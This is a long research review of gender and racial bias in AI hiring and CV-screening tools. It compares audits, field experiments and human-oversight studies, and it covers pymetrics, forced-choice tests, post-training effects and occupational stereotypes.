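Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If the four decisions were independent and each rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, only about 3% would be rejected all four times (0.418⁴). Of the 522 people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation. That is only about 21 people, but it is far more than the one in 6,000 that the same calculation predicts. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline, calculated from each position's rejection rate, and also found more repeated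 rejection than chance would produce.

One likely reason for the repeated rejections is that pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance can count against them at every client. Some applicants may also have been poor candidates for all the jobs they applied for. The study had no independent measure of ability, so it can't show how many of the rejections were mistakes.

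The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But people don't apply for every job, and when the simulation drew only on jobs that similar applicants had tried, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

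The study's human comparison was Kline, Rose and Walters's field experiment, where repeated rejection was about as common as it would be if employers decided independently. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the applicants were fictitious and designed to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on whom to reject. Real applicants differ in ability, which alone would lead separate recruiters to reject some of the same people.

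Language models could cause the same problem even if employers bought them from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes. Bone and colleagues found that the models' biases are correlated too, so that all the models reject members of some groups more often than members of others.

### What a pooled audit misses

The main disparities in the pymetrics data concern race. American regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, which flags a selection process if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most-selected group's. With all positions combined, the programs recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, so the system passes with a ratio of 0.90.

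The result changed when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately and counted only statistically significant disparities. About 10.6% of positions failed the rule for Black applicants, and those positions received 25.9% of applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions failed, and those positions received 14.7% of applications from Asian applicants. Pooling the positions had hidden these disparities, just as an average gender gap near zero can hide opposite biases in different occupations.

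The study found much less evidence of gender disparities. The programs recommended 55.1% of women and 55.7% of men, and 17 positions failed the four-fifths rule for women and one for men. However, about half of the applicants had no recorded gender. Also, at a selection rate of 56%, the rule does not flag gaps smaller than about 11 percentage points. That threshold is several times the typical gap in the field experiments, so a gender gap as large as human employers' could go undetected.

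### Does a human reviewer solve the problem?

An employer might hope to catch a model's mistakes by having a person make the final choice. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works for racial bias, using only male candidates. They recruited 528 people online, who completed 1,526 screening tasks for 16 occupations. In each task, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White, two were equally qualified and from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was unqualified.

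Participants first chose without advice, then with simulated AI recommendations. The moderate bias towards White candidates matched that of three real models, and the moderate bias against them was the reverse. Strongly biased recommendations included every qualified candidate from one group and none from the other. The table shows how often participants chose more White candidates than non-White ones.

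| AI advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Strongly favours White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favours non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Strongly favours non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

When the advice was moderately biased, Wilson and colleagues found no significant difference between it and participants' choices. Even participants who called the advice poor often followed it. For high-status jobs, strong advice against White candidates made participants about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly White candidates.

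The candidates were equally qualified, so participants could follow the advice without choosing a weaker candidate. People might resist more if a model recommended someone clearly worse. Most participants also had little or no experience of hiring, and professionals might be more sceptical.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), a study for the European Commission's research centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some participants decided alone, while others had advice from one of two programs, neither of which was a language model. One program ignored gender and nationality. The other used both and strongly favoured men, and the researchers warned participants that relying on it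 might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair and discriminatory programs equally often, in 55% of cases, according to Gaudeul and colleagues' conference summary. Random choice between two applicants would match the advice about half the time, so they were far from obedient. But the warning didn't make them trust the discriminatory program any less. Advice from the fair program reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

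Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, seem to have used AI advice more successfully. They search a database of CVs for people to contact about a vacancy, and can first look at a list recommended by a program that compares the text of CVs and advertisements. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies. Recruiters contacted women at 0.81 times the rate they contacted men when they ignored the list, and at 0.85 times when they used it. If they had contacted only the program's top choices, the ratio would have been 0.70.

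These ratios compare all the women in the database with all the men, so a month with many vacancies for builders could lower the ratios without any bias. Recruiters also chose when to use the list, so the vacancies in the two groups may differ. Still, a list with few women did not obviously lead recruiters to contact fewer women.

The Jobindex recruiters could search for people the program had missed, whereas Wilson and colleagues' participants had to choose from the five CVs in front of them. A recruiter who sees only the applicants a model has recommended is even more limited, because they can't choose anyone the model rejected. An employer that wants human review to matter therefore has to let reviewers see rejected applications and allow enough time to read them.

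### Who applies

A model can also affect hiring before it reads any applications, by changing who applies. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026), published by the labour-economics institute IZA, reports an experiment in which 1,191 people in Britain wrote a short application about their performance on a maths task. Each person then decided whether to apply under four kinds of evaluation. An applicant earned £16 for ranking first in a group of four and nothing otherwise, while anyone who didn't apply received £4.

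| Who evaluates | Women who applied | Men who applied |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | 33.4% | 33.1% |
| Human, after seeing GPT-4o's score | 31.0% | 32.4% |
| GPT-4o, after seeing the human's score | 29.8% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o only | 28.8% | 30.0% |

Replacing the human with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reduced applications by 4.6 percentage points among women and 3.2 among men. Irlenbusch and colleagues conclude that the effect is stronger for women, but the evidence for a difference is weak. Most of the drop came from people who had avoided competing in an earlier task. In that group, applications fell by 4.2 points among women and 4.5 among men.

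Some of the people who stayed away would have done well. GPT-4o gave women who avoided competition an average score of 6.2 out of 10, higher than the 5.9 they had expected and the 4.7 it gave men who liked competing.

Telling candidates that the evaluator would know their gender had no detectable effect on whether they applied, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect of several points in either direction.

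Evidence from real vacancies suggests that AI assessment can instead attract women. Irlenbusch and colleagues describe field experiments by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci in which the prospect of AI assessment more than doubled the share of women among the top applicants for technology jobs, mainly because women expected it to be less prejudiced. That result deserves more weight for technology jobs because the applicants were seeking real jobs, though they may also have been reacting to what the use of AI suggested about the employer. Either way, an audit that starts with submitted applications would miss the effect.

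### Human recruiters as the alternative

The usual objection to excluding models is that human recruiters discriminate too, so removing a model could make hiring less fair. In Avery and colleagues' experiments, human evaluators scored women lower than men when they could see names, but not when they could also see an AI's scores. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) cites a field study by Pisanelli in which automated CV screening reduced the gender gap in interview invitations by almost two-thirds. Irlenbusch and colleagues give the reduction as 43 percentage points. If both descriptions are right, the original gap was about 65 points. That is so much larger than the gaps in field experiments that the result probably doesn't apply to ordinary hiring.

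Models are also easier to audit than humans, but that offers applicants little protection if a model's owner refuses. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics's models judge the same 939 people again, which nobody could ask hundreds of recruiters to do. The researchers could do this only because pymetrics agreed to share its data, and they worry that their findings will discourage other companies from doing the same.

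Keeping models out would also leave employers with more applications than they can read. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), companies now receive nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022. An employer without a model might read only the first hundred or rely on personal referrals, and neither method is obviously fairer than using a model. Models should therefore be compared with what recruiters do under a normal workload rather than with a careful reading of every CV.

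An experiment could settle much of this by randomly assigning real vacancies to human screening, model screening or a recruiter with a model's advice, and telling candidates before they apply which one will be used. Researchers would add an audit experiment to measure the gender gap in each occupation. They would also need to follow the same real applicants across many employers to count repeated rejections, and interview a random sample of rejected applicants to find out how many were good. None of the studies above does all of this.

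Employers should keep models out of screening if model advice made the gender gap larger or left more good applicants with no interviews anywhere, even if hiring took longer. If recruiters did better with the advice, excluding models would protect applicants from the model but expose them to worse human decisions. The experiment wouldn't persuade someone who thinks every applicant is owed a decision by an accountable person, but that person would still have to explain how a recruiter could make such a decision for each of 2,404 applicants.

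## Which sex models favour on average

On average, human employers treat male and female applicants about equally, so a model that mirrored them would do the same or slightly favour women.

Most models released since 2024 favour women. But estimates of the preference range from almost nothing to more than 80 percentage points, and much of that variation comes from how researchers ask the question.

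### One applicant at a time

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, by Zhenyu Gao, Wenxi Jiang and Yutong Yan, is the study closest to a field experiment. They used 6,007 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, chosen to match the companies in Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment. For nearly every advertisement they created eight pairs of fictitious candidates, each a man and a woman with the same education, work history and age. Half had distinctively Black names and half had distinctively White ones. Each model played a hiring manager, saw one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

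This gave 48,048 pairs per model. In each pair, the model could call back both candidates, neither, only the woman or only the man, so:

women's callback rate = (both + only the woman) ÷ pairs

men's callback rate = (both + only the man) ÷ pairs

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels "both":

gap = (only the woman − only the man) ÷ pairs

GPT-3.5-turbo called back only the woman in 827 pairs and only the man in 1,750, so its gap is (827 − 1,750) ÷ 48,048, or −1.92 percentage points. In the other 45,471 pairs, it made the same decision for the woman and the man. Those pairs don't show which sex the model prefers, but they belong in the denominator because a model that treats both applicants alike in most pairs discriminates less often.

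If sex made no difference, each of the 2,577 split decisions would be like a coin toss. The man would win about 1,289 of them, give or take 25, and 1,750 is far outside that range. Pairs built on the same advertisement aren't fully independent, but the 95% interval that allows for this is still −2.13 to −1.71.

| Model | Candidates called back | Only the woman | Only the man | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
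| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 3,926 | 1,137 | +5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46% | 3,008 | 1,991 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57% | 1,484 | 597 | +1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 3,503 | 3,097 | +0.84 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 45% | 2,008 | 1,681 | +0.68 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 1,531 | 1,208 | +0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 1,502 | 1,200 | +0.63 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51% | 1,087 | 834 | +0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 1,016 | 819 | +0.41 |
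| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 586 | 499 | +0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 45% | 1,886 | 1,873 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 81% | 1,684 | 1,738 | −0.11 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 827 | 1,750 | −1.92 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, is the only model that clearly favoured men. Ten of the twelve later models favoured women, and the other two showed no gap. Gemma's gap in favour of women was small and could be due to chance, given how many models the study tested.

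Nine of the twelve later models have gaps within a point of zero, roughly the same as human employers at these companies. GPT-3.5-turbo, whose preferences look most like traditional sexism, is further from zero and so is a poor match for the human record on gender. The later models' similarity to employers isn't good evidence that they mirror them, because a model that ignored sex would also have a gap of zero. A better test is whether the models' preferences vary between occupations as employers' do.

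The same percentage-point gap in callback rates is also proportionally larger for a strict screener than for a lenient one. Claude 3 Haiku called back a quarter of candidates, so its 5.80-point gap means it called back about 28% of women and 22% of men. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected so few candidates, about 10% of women and 8% of men, that its bias is easier to see in its rejections than in its callbacks.

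Gemini-2.5-flash split 3,759 pairs, or 7.8% of them, favouring men and women almost equally often. Its average gap is therefore nil, but it fails the equal-treatment rule, which has to hold for every application. It may have been reacting to particular names more than to sex. The study did not give the same profile two men's names of the same race, which would have shown how often a model's decision changes for reasons unrelated to sex.

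The models also saw only the company, job title, location and date of each advertisement, without the description of the work that an ordinary employer would supply. GPT-oss-120b called back 45% of candidates in this test but 13% in the same study's test of racial bias, which used similar profiles. The study does not explain the difference, so that model's figures deserve less trust.

### Choosing between two applicants

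Rozado found a much larger preference when he made models choose between two candidates. He gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again. Across 70 professions, the models picked the woman 56.9% of the time, a gap of 13.8 points. All 22 favoured women, and neither larger models nor those trained to reason at length were less biased. When he replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and assigned each label equally often to men and women, the choices evened out, so the names must have caused the difference.

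The order of the CVs mattered even more. The models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 significantly preferred the first position. Because each sex came first equally often, we can calculate from the two averages that women won about 70% of the time when listed first and 43% when listed second, while men won about 57% and 30%. Moving a candidate from second to first therefore raised their chance of being chosen by about 27 percentage points, roughly twice the advantage of being a woman.

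If an employer always lists applicants alphabetically, someone called Adams could gain more from being listed first than any woman gains from her sex. Rozado balanced the order, which stops position from distorting the average gender gap. But balancing also pulls the result towards 50%, because when a model chooses purely by position, it picks the woman exactly half the time.

Wang and colleagues also made models choose between two CVs, but across 177 occupations and with candidates whose qualifications differed. All 20 post-trained models favoured women, including GPT-5. The pooled estimate implies that a woman is chosen over an otherwise equal man about 53% of the time, a gap of about six points. The order of the CVs had no effect on average, though opposite preferences in different models could have cancelled out. Every CV stated the candidate's sex, race and disability status in a separate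 block, which may have made sex more prominent than a name would. When Rozado added a line giving the candidate's sex, models chose the woman 58.9% of the time, up from 56.9%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models amplify a human preference for women from 4% to 13%, but these figures are not comparable. The 4% is a ratio of callback rates from employers who could call back both applicants or neither, while the 13% comes from models that had to choose one candidate. These two kinds of measure can differ widely even for the same model. In the table above, GPT-4o-mini called back only about 3% more women than men, but when it called back just one of a pair, it chose the woman 2.5 times as often as the man.

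The largest preferences appear when models choose between candidates who differ only in name. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten tests of occupational gender bias on the same ten models. In a forced choice between equal candidates, the average gap was 37 points in favour of women. The gap was 62 points for GPT-5.2, equivalent to picking the woman about 81% of the time, and 83 points for Qwen3-235B. DeepSeek V3.2, MiMo V2.5 and Mistral Large were close to even. This test had only 12 items, so the figures for single models are rough.

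Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time, replying that it could not decide "based solely on names". Guey and colleagues think this was arguably the right response and left the model out of the average instead of counting it as unbiased. A real screener seldom has to choose between candidates who differ only in name, so these refusals don't show what the model would do with two different CVs.

### Scoring applicants

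Other audits have the model score each CV. For *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), Jiafu An and three co-authors had OpenAI's GPT score about 361,000 CVs out of 100, with names that signalled sex and race. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, a White woman's chance of being hired would be 1.4 percentage points higher than a similar White man's, a Black woman's would be 1.7 points higher, and a Black man's would be 1.4 points lower.

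Women's advantage over men was therefore 1.4 points among White candidates and 3.1 points among Black candidates. Comparing only women with men would have missed the model's penalty for Black men, and comparing only Black with White candidates would have shown little difference, because the gain for Black women nearly cancelled the loss for Black men. The penalty for Black men may not be typical of later models. In Wang and colleagues' data, Black candidates of both sexes had an advantage, and being a woman added about as much for Black candidates as for White ones.

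Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each of 801 real applications for teaching jobs, one for every combination of two sexes and four racial groups. Women's versions scored moderately higher across the eight models. For GPT-3.5, the result held when they reworded the prompt, removed the interview transcripts, or moved the job from a diverse Texas district to a mostly White one in West Virginia. But 67% of the applicants were women, and a preference for women as teachers may not extend to other work.

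The preference also appears in Japanese. For *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) rewrote 60 CVs in the standard Japanese format and gave each one twelve men's and twelve women's names. Five models, instructed entirely in Japanese, scored the women an average of 0.16 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preferences, and only Llama 3.3 70B had no significant one. Japanese companies have few women in management, so this is some evidence against the idea that models absorb the hiring culture of the language they work in. However, the CVs were translated from English.

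The models Rozado tested all preferred women when they had to choose between candidates. They also scored women higher when they saw one CV at a time, but the difference was negligible and wasn't statistically significant for any single model.

### How one preference produces different numbers

The same model can look nearly fair in one test and strongly biased in another. Suppose a model rates applicants on an internal scale from 0 to 10 and always rates the woman's version of a CV 0.1 higher than the man's.

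- Asked to choose between the two versions, it picks the woman every time, and the gap is +100 points.
- Asked for a score, it gives women 0.1 more on average, which looks trivial.
- Asked for a yes or no with a cutoff at 7, it changes its decision only when the man's version falls between 6.9 and 7. If applicants are spread evenly over the scale, that is 1% of them, and the gap is +1 point.

These numbers can all be correct because they measure different things. A forced choice shows which way a model breaks ties, and a yes-or-no test shows how many applicants are affected when the model screens them one by one. The most relevant test for an employer is the one that most resembles its own hiring process. If an employer has a model score 500 applicants and then interviews the top five, tiny differences in score can decide who gets an interview, so even a very small average difference between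 the sexes can matter.

When software acts on a model's most likely answer, a steady lean of a few percentage points can also make the decision nearly certain. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) tested six "decision models", a new type that returns a probability for each option instead of writing a reply. One was asked to guess who had written a child's sentence that gave no clue to the child's sex. On average, it put the probability of a girl as opposed to a boy at 59%, but when its top answer was one of those two, it was "girl" 89% of the time.

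Havinga also asked the six models to make 70 kinds of yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa. Five were significantly more favourable to women, by at most 1.5 percentage points in average probability. Describing the person as a woman instead of a man changed between 1% and 3.5% of the top answers. Guey and colleagues found no average gap on a similar test, but with at most 40 items they could easily have missed a difference that small.

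The test format can even change which sex a model favours. GPT-3.5 favoured women in Gaebler and colleagues' scores but men in the yes-or-no decisions of *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* The result of a yes-or-no test depends on the applicants near the cutoff, and because GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of applicants, those near its cutoff were the weakest. The model might rate strong women above strong men and weak women below weak men, which would fit both results. But the studies also differed in the jobs, the prompts and perhaps the version of the model, so this is only one possible explanation.

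Even audits of the same model version have produced conflicting results. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two audits of CV screening by one GPT-3.5 release. One found extensive gender and racial bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation.

Older audits conflict partly because they tested different kinds of system. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) studied embedding models, which turn documents into lists of numbers so that a program can match CVs to vacancies. Rozado summarises their result as a preference for White-associated names and a disadvantage for Black men. JobFair (2024) tested how ten language models assessed real CVs, and Hoffstedde and colleagues report that seven were significantly biased against men in at least one of three industries. Neither study covers a current model, but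 JobFair shows that the preference for women was already common in 2024.

One audit also does not establish which model is the fairest. Guey and colleagues compared how eight of their tests ranked the models and found that the rankings agreed no more than they would by chance. With so few models, they could rule out only strong agreement, but an employer choosing a model would need strong agreement to rely on such a ranking, so the table from *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* is a bad guide.

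### Hired more often, offered less

A model can favour women in one kind of hiring decision and men in another. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven models 120 real CVs from 24 fields and asked separately how qualified each candidate was, whether to hire them, and what to pay them. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to say yes to hiring a woman than an otherwise identical man, and most rated women as better qualified. But every model except GPT-4 and Gemini tended to offer women less pay.

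The pay gap was usually small. It was widest for Mistral in consulting, where women were offered 89 cents for every dollar offered to men. Averaged over all fields, the gap was under three cents. Gerszberg and colleagues note that this is smaller than the American pay gap, which they put at 16 cents among full-time workers. The comparison is weak reassurance, because the national figure covers men and women in different jobs with different experience, whereas the models were proposing pay for the same CV.

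The two results are compatible. In the pay question, the model was told that it was excited to make the candidate an offer, so any preference about whom to hire no longer mattered. The model may then have used what it had learned about men's and women's salaries. An audit that measures only callbacks, as field experiments on employers do, would miss an effect on pay.

Gerszberg and colleagues also tried two changes to the prompt: asking the model to explain its answer, and telling it to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by judging everyone fairly. Neither reliably reduced bias. Asking for an explanation mostly made the models stricter, cutting hires by 15% to 40% depending on the names and the rest of the prompt.

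The diversity statement seems to have backfired on the hiring question. In the tests with men's and women's names, it made the difference between the sexes statistically clearer in five of the six models. With one of the modified prompts, a Llama model became up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man. The word "diversity" may have led the models to favour women, even though the same sentence included a request for fairness.

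The study began as a 2024 thesis, and all its models date from 2023 or early 2024. It shows that hiring and pay can diverge, but not that they do in current models.

### Did post-training cause the preference?

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* suggests that post-training turned a bias towards men, learned from human text, into one towards women. Its data support this only weakly. The study tested just one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, which had already been through post-training, so it never compares a model with and without post-training. Other audits found that GPT-3.5 favoured women, so it is unclear whether the bias reversed at all.

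The study also reports that models favouring White candidates tend to favour men, and suggests that one mechanism may shift both biases. Across the thirteen models tested for both, the correlation between the racial and sex gaps is about 0.3, but it falls to about zero without GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku had by far the largest preference for women but no significant racial gap, while Llama-3.1-8B had the largest preference for Black candidates and only a modest one for women.

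Comparing the same model before and after post-training gives better evidence. In the ten pairs that Wang and colleagues compared, post-training made an existing preference for women about five times as large.

But "fivefold" is misleading about the cause, because post-training made the models respond more strongly to everything. One can correct for this by asking how many extra years of education would help a candidate as much as being a woman did. Dividing the effect of being a woman by the effect of one year of education gives:

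before post-training: 0.0255 ÷ 0.0214 = 1.2 years

after post-training: 0.1263 ÷ 0.0967 = 1.3 years

Measured this way, the preference barely changed. When measured against work experience, grades or skills instead, it grew by between 15% and 50%. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from models choosing less randomly, which made a faint existing preference visible. These ratios are rough because the pretrained effects are small and imprecise, but they are far below five.

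Anthropic researchers had seen the same thing on another task in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), where models trained on human preferences had higher gender-bias scores than earlier versions. They attributed this to the training narrowing the range of answers a model gives. They got similar scores from a model without this training by lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are.

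Greater decisiveness can't fully explain the change, because it would strengthen a model's existing leanings in both directions. Gadhia and colleagues found that in OLMo 3's stories the odds of a worker being a woman rose across occupations. Training on example answers multiplied the odds by 2.31, which was most of the total rise. The multiple reached 2.77 after training on preferences and 3.14 after training on checkable tasks, though the estimates are too imprecise to be sure that these later stages added anything. The example answers mostly associated the occupations in the study with men, so copying them should have pushed the model towards men. As in the study of the first OLMo, the pretrained model needed a different kind of prompt, which could explain part of the change.

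*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) used a different task, measuring the expertise that models displayed when the prompt mentioned a demographic group and an occupation. Post-training generally raised the scores but left the order of the groups much the same.

The most likely explanation is that post-training strengthens a preference for women that many models already have, by an amount that depends on the model and the task. Nobody has shown that developers intended this. Models may learn in post-training to avoid statements that demean women, and then generalise this too broadly. *BiasLab* (2026) asked models whether men or women make better leaders, and they rejected claims of male superiority more firmly than they endorsed claims of female superiority. A model that avoids slighting women more strongly than it avoids slighting men would tend to choose the woman when two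 candidates are equal, even if it does not rate women as better.

Wang and colleagues' data suggest another way the advantage for women could arise. Post-trained models gave women more credit than men for the same skills and experience, and this accounted for most of the advantage that post-training added. The advantage shrank when a CV listed no work experience. An employer might do the same if they believed that women had to overcome more to earn the same record. That would be statistical discrimination in women's favour. It would make the models' choices more accurate only if the belief was true of the applicants being assessed, which none of these audits measured.

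## Where models still follow occupational stereotypes

In the field experiments, employers tend to favour whichever sex already holds most of the jobs in an occupation. A model may follow the same pattern even if it favours women on average or has no average preference. The table shows the gender gap in callbacks, in percentage points, for four hypothetical models in three occupations.

| Model | 10% women | 50% women | 90% women | Average |
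|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores sex | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows stereotypes | −3 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| Favours women equally everywhere | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Favours women and follows stereotypes | 0 | +3 | +6 | +3 |

An audit that reports only averages can't distinguish the model that ignores sex from the one that follows stereotypes. Testing a single male-dominated occupation isn't enough either. The model in the bottom row would look fair to an engineering firm, although it gives women a six-point advantage in nursing.

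### Six models and 98 occupations

*Automating inequality?*, a Bocconi University study published in *PNAS* on 16 November 2026, looked at how the gap varies between occupations. It grew out of a project that Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) had presented as *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*.

The researchers asked models to write CVs for 98 American occupations, varying only the jobseeker's sex in each request. They then had models score the CVs and suggest a salary. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, lists the six models as OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek 3.2 and Mistral Large 3. Together the models wrote 35,280 CVs, or 60 per model for each occupation.

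Across all occupations, women's and men's average scores were almost identical. But women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80%.

The researchers also simulated a first round of selection based on the scores. In the occupations with under 10% women, a woman was 4.8 percentage points less likely than a man to get through. This gap matters more to a jobseeker when fewer applicants pass. To get through as many times as a man does with 100 applications, a woman would need about 111 if half the men pass and about 132 if a fifth of them do.

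Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School says in SMC España's collection of expert reactions, *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), that the result explains why earlier studies contradicted one another. He argues that the penalties for men and women cancel out, so an AI can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation. This is slightly overstated, because a gap that is negative in some occupations and positive in others has to pass through zero somewhere, probably in occupations with a fairly even mix of men and women. However, employers have the least reason to worry about stereotypes in those occupations.

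The 4.8-point figure also covers a narrower set of jobs than news reports may suggest. It applies to occupations with under 10% women, which are mostly manual ones such as carpentry and electrical work. Antipov's headline is about women in IT, but women hold more than a tenth of American computing jobs.

Elass (2024) registered the experiment in May 2024, which makes it harder to choose the most striking results afterwards. The registration lists gender differences in the CVs and in screening rates as the main outcomes, but not differences in pay, so the pay results may be more exploratory. The researchers also departed from parts of the plan. They had intended to generate 45,000 CVs, and several of the models they used did not exist in 2024.

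### How writing and screening add up

Most of the audits in the previous section changed the name on a CV. The Bocconi researchers also let models write a different CV for each sex, as a jobseeker's chatbot might. The models more often described women as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion.

To find out how much these choices reveal, the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to sex from the CVs. They then trained a classifier to guess whether a model had written each CV for a man or a woman. It was right 81% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing if the two groups were the same size.

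Deleting names before screening can therefore leave a good deal of information about applicants' sex. But 81% is probably too high for most real applicants, because the models had to invent much of each CV. When the researchers supplied details of the candidate's education and experience, the CVs for men and women became more alike. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) notes that the figure comes from experimental text and doesn't measure how easily an employer could identify a real applicant's sex.

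A woman can then lose out in two ways, through the wording of her CV and through the screener's response to her sex. The researchers looked at these separately by changing the stated sex on a finished CV. The logic is easiest to see if "her CV" means one a model wrote for a woman and "his CV" means one it wrote for a man:

total gap = label effect + wording effect

label effect = score(her CV, labelled female) − score(her CV, labelled male)

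wording effect = score(her CV, labelled male) − score(his CV, labelled male)

In a hypothetical example, her CV scores 78 out of 100 when labeled as a woman's and 79 when labeled as a man's, while his CV scores 80. The label lowers her score by one point and the wording by another, for a total gap of −2.

In the real experiment, the models scored the same document differently when the researchers changed the candidate's stated sex. The wording that models had chosen for men and women also affected the scores. An audit that only swaps names measures the effect of stated sex but misses the effect of wording. Removing names takes away the label, but the wording can still affect the scores.

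Giving the models more detail about the candidate reduced differences in the CVs but did not eliminate the bias in scoring. A woman who gives a chatbot a full work history can therefore expect a less stereotyped CV, but she can't control how the employer's model responds to her name.

Other researchers have found less difference in how models write about men and women. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German CVs written by several families of models. Men's and women's CVs were about the same length and contained similar numbers of "agentic" words, which suggest ambition or assertiveness, and "communal" words, which suggest warmth or cooperation.

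The two studies may be compatible, because counting words from a list is a cruder test than training a classifier. A CV with the phrase "took on the office rota" may contain no communal words, but a classifier can learn that models use the phrase more often for women. The studies also used different languages and occupations. Still, the German result is a reason not to assume that every model writes noticeably warmer CVs for women.

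### Comparison with human employers

The Bocconi scores broadly resemble the human gender gradient. In both, men have the advantage in mostly male occupations and women in mostly female ones.

Galos and Coppock's line for human employers gives a gap of −2.6 points in an occupation with 5% women and +4.3 points in one with 90%, so men face the larger penalty. The models' penalties for men and women were about equal. If the models' gaps fell on a straight line between those same two occupations, the line would cross zero at around 48% women, compared with 37% for employers. The 48% figure is rough because it relies on the two ends of the range and a guess at the average share of women in each group.

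The size of the two biases can't be compared directly. A gap of 2.7% in scores is not a gap of 2.7 percentage points in callbacks, which also depends on how closely candidates are bunched around the cutoff:

gap in callbacks ≈ gap in score × share of candidates per score point near the cutoff

Suppose women lose two points on a 100-point scale. If 1% of candidates fall on each point near the cutoff, the callback gap is about −2 percentage points. If the scores are bunched and 5% fall on each point, the gap is about −10 percentage points.

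The 4.8-point result from the simulated selection is in the right units to compare with employers, but it doesn't show that models are nearly twice as biased, because it depends on how many candidates the researchers let through. The comparison is also uneven because field experiments send out CVs with equivalent content, while the Bocconi CVs could differ in their wording too.

Even if the models' pattern of bias matched employers' exactly, that wouldn't prove that the models had learned how employers behave. A model can link jobs with the people who usually do them without reproducing employers' decisions, although Carrasco Farré calls AI a mirror of the labour market. The models may be following a stereotype that many employers no longer act on.

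Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found a similar pattern in Mexico. They created more than 14,000 CVs for six occupations and had one language model score each CV, while they changed only the candidate's name and stated gender. Women applying to be truck drivers scored higher when the CV presented them as men, and men applying to be nurses or primary school teachers scored higher when it presented them as women.

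One important exception was that the model also favoured women as chief financial officers, even though men hold most such posts. An occupation's share of women therefore does not fully predict which gender a model will favour, just as it did not fully predict which gender human employers favoured.

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found the same occupational pattern using 332,044 Indian job advertisements. The models recommended Ms. X less often in male-dominated occupations and more often in those associated with women. Most of the models also favoured men overall, especially for better-paid jobs. Recommendations also varied with the wording of the advertisement, following traditional ideas about which work suits men and women.

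Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also asked the models to take on different personalities. Stereotyping fell when the personality was less agreeable, which they think is because models are normally too agreeable. An agreeable model may choose the candidate a recruiter seems likely to expect. But the models had to choose between two candidates identified only by a title, so they had little except the stereotype to base the choice on.

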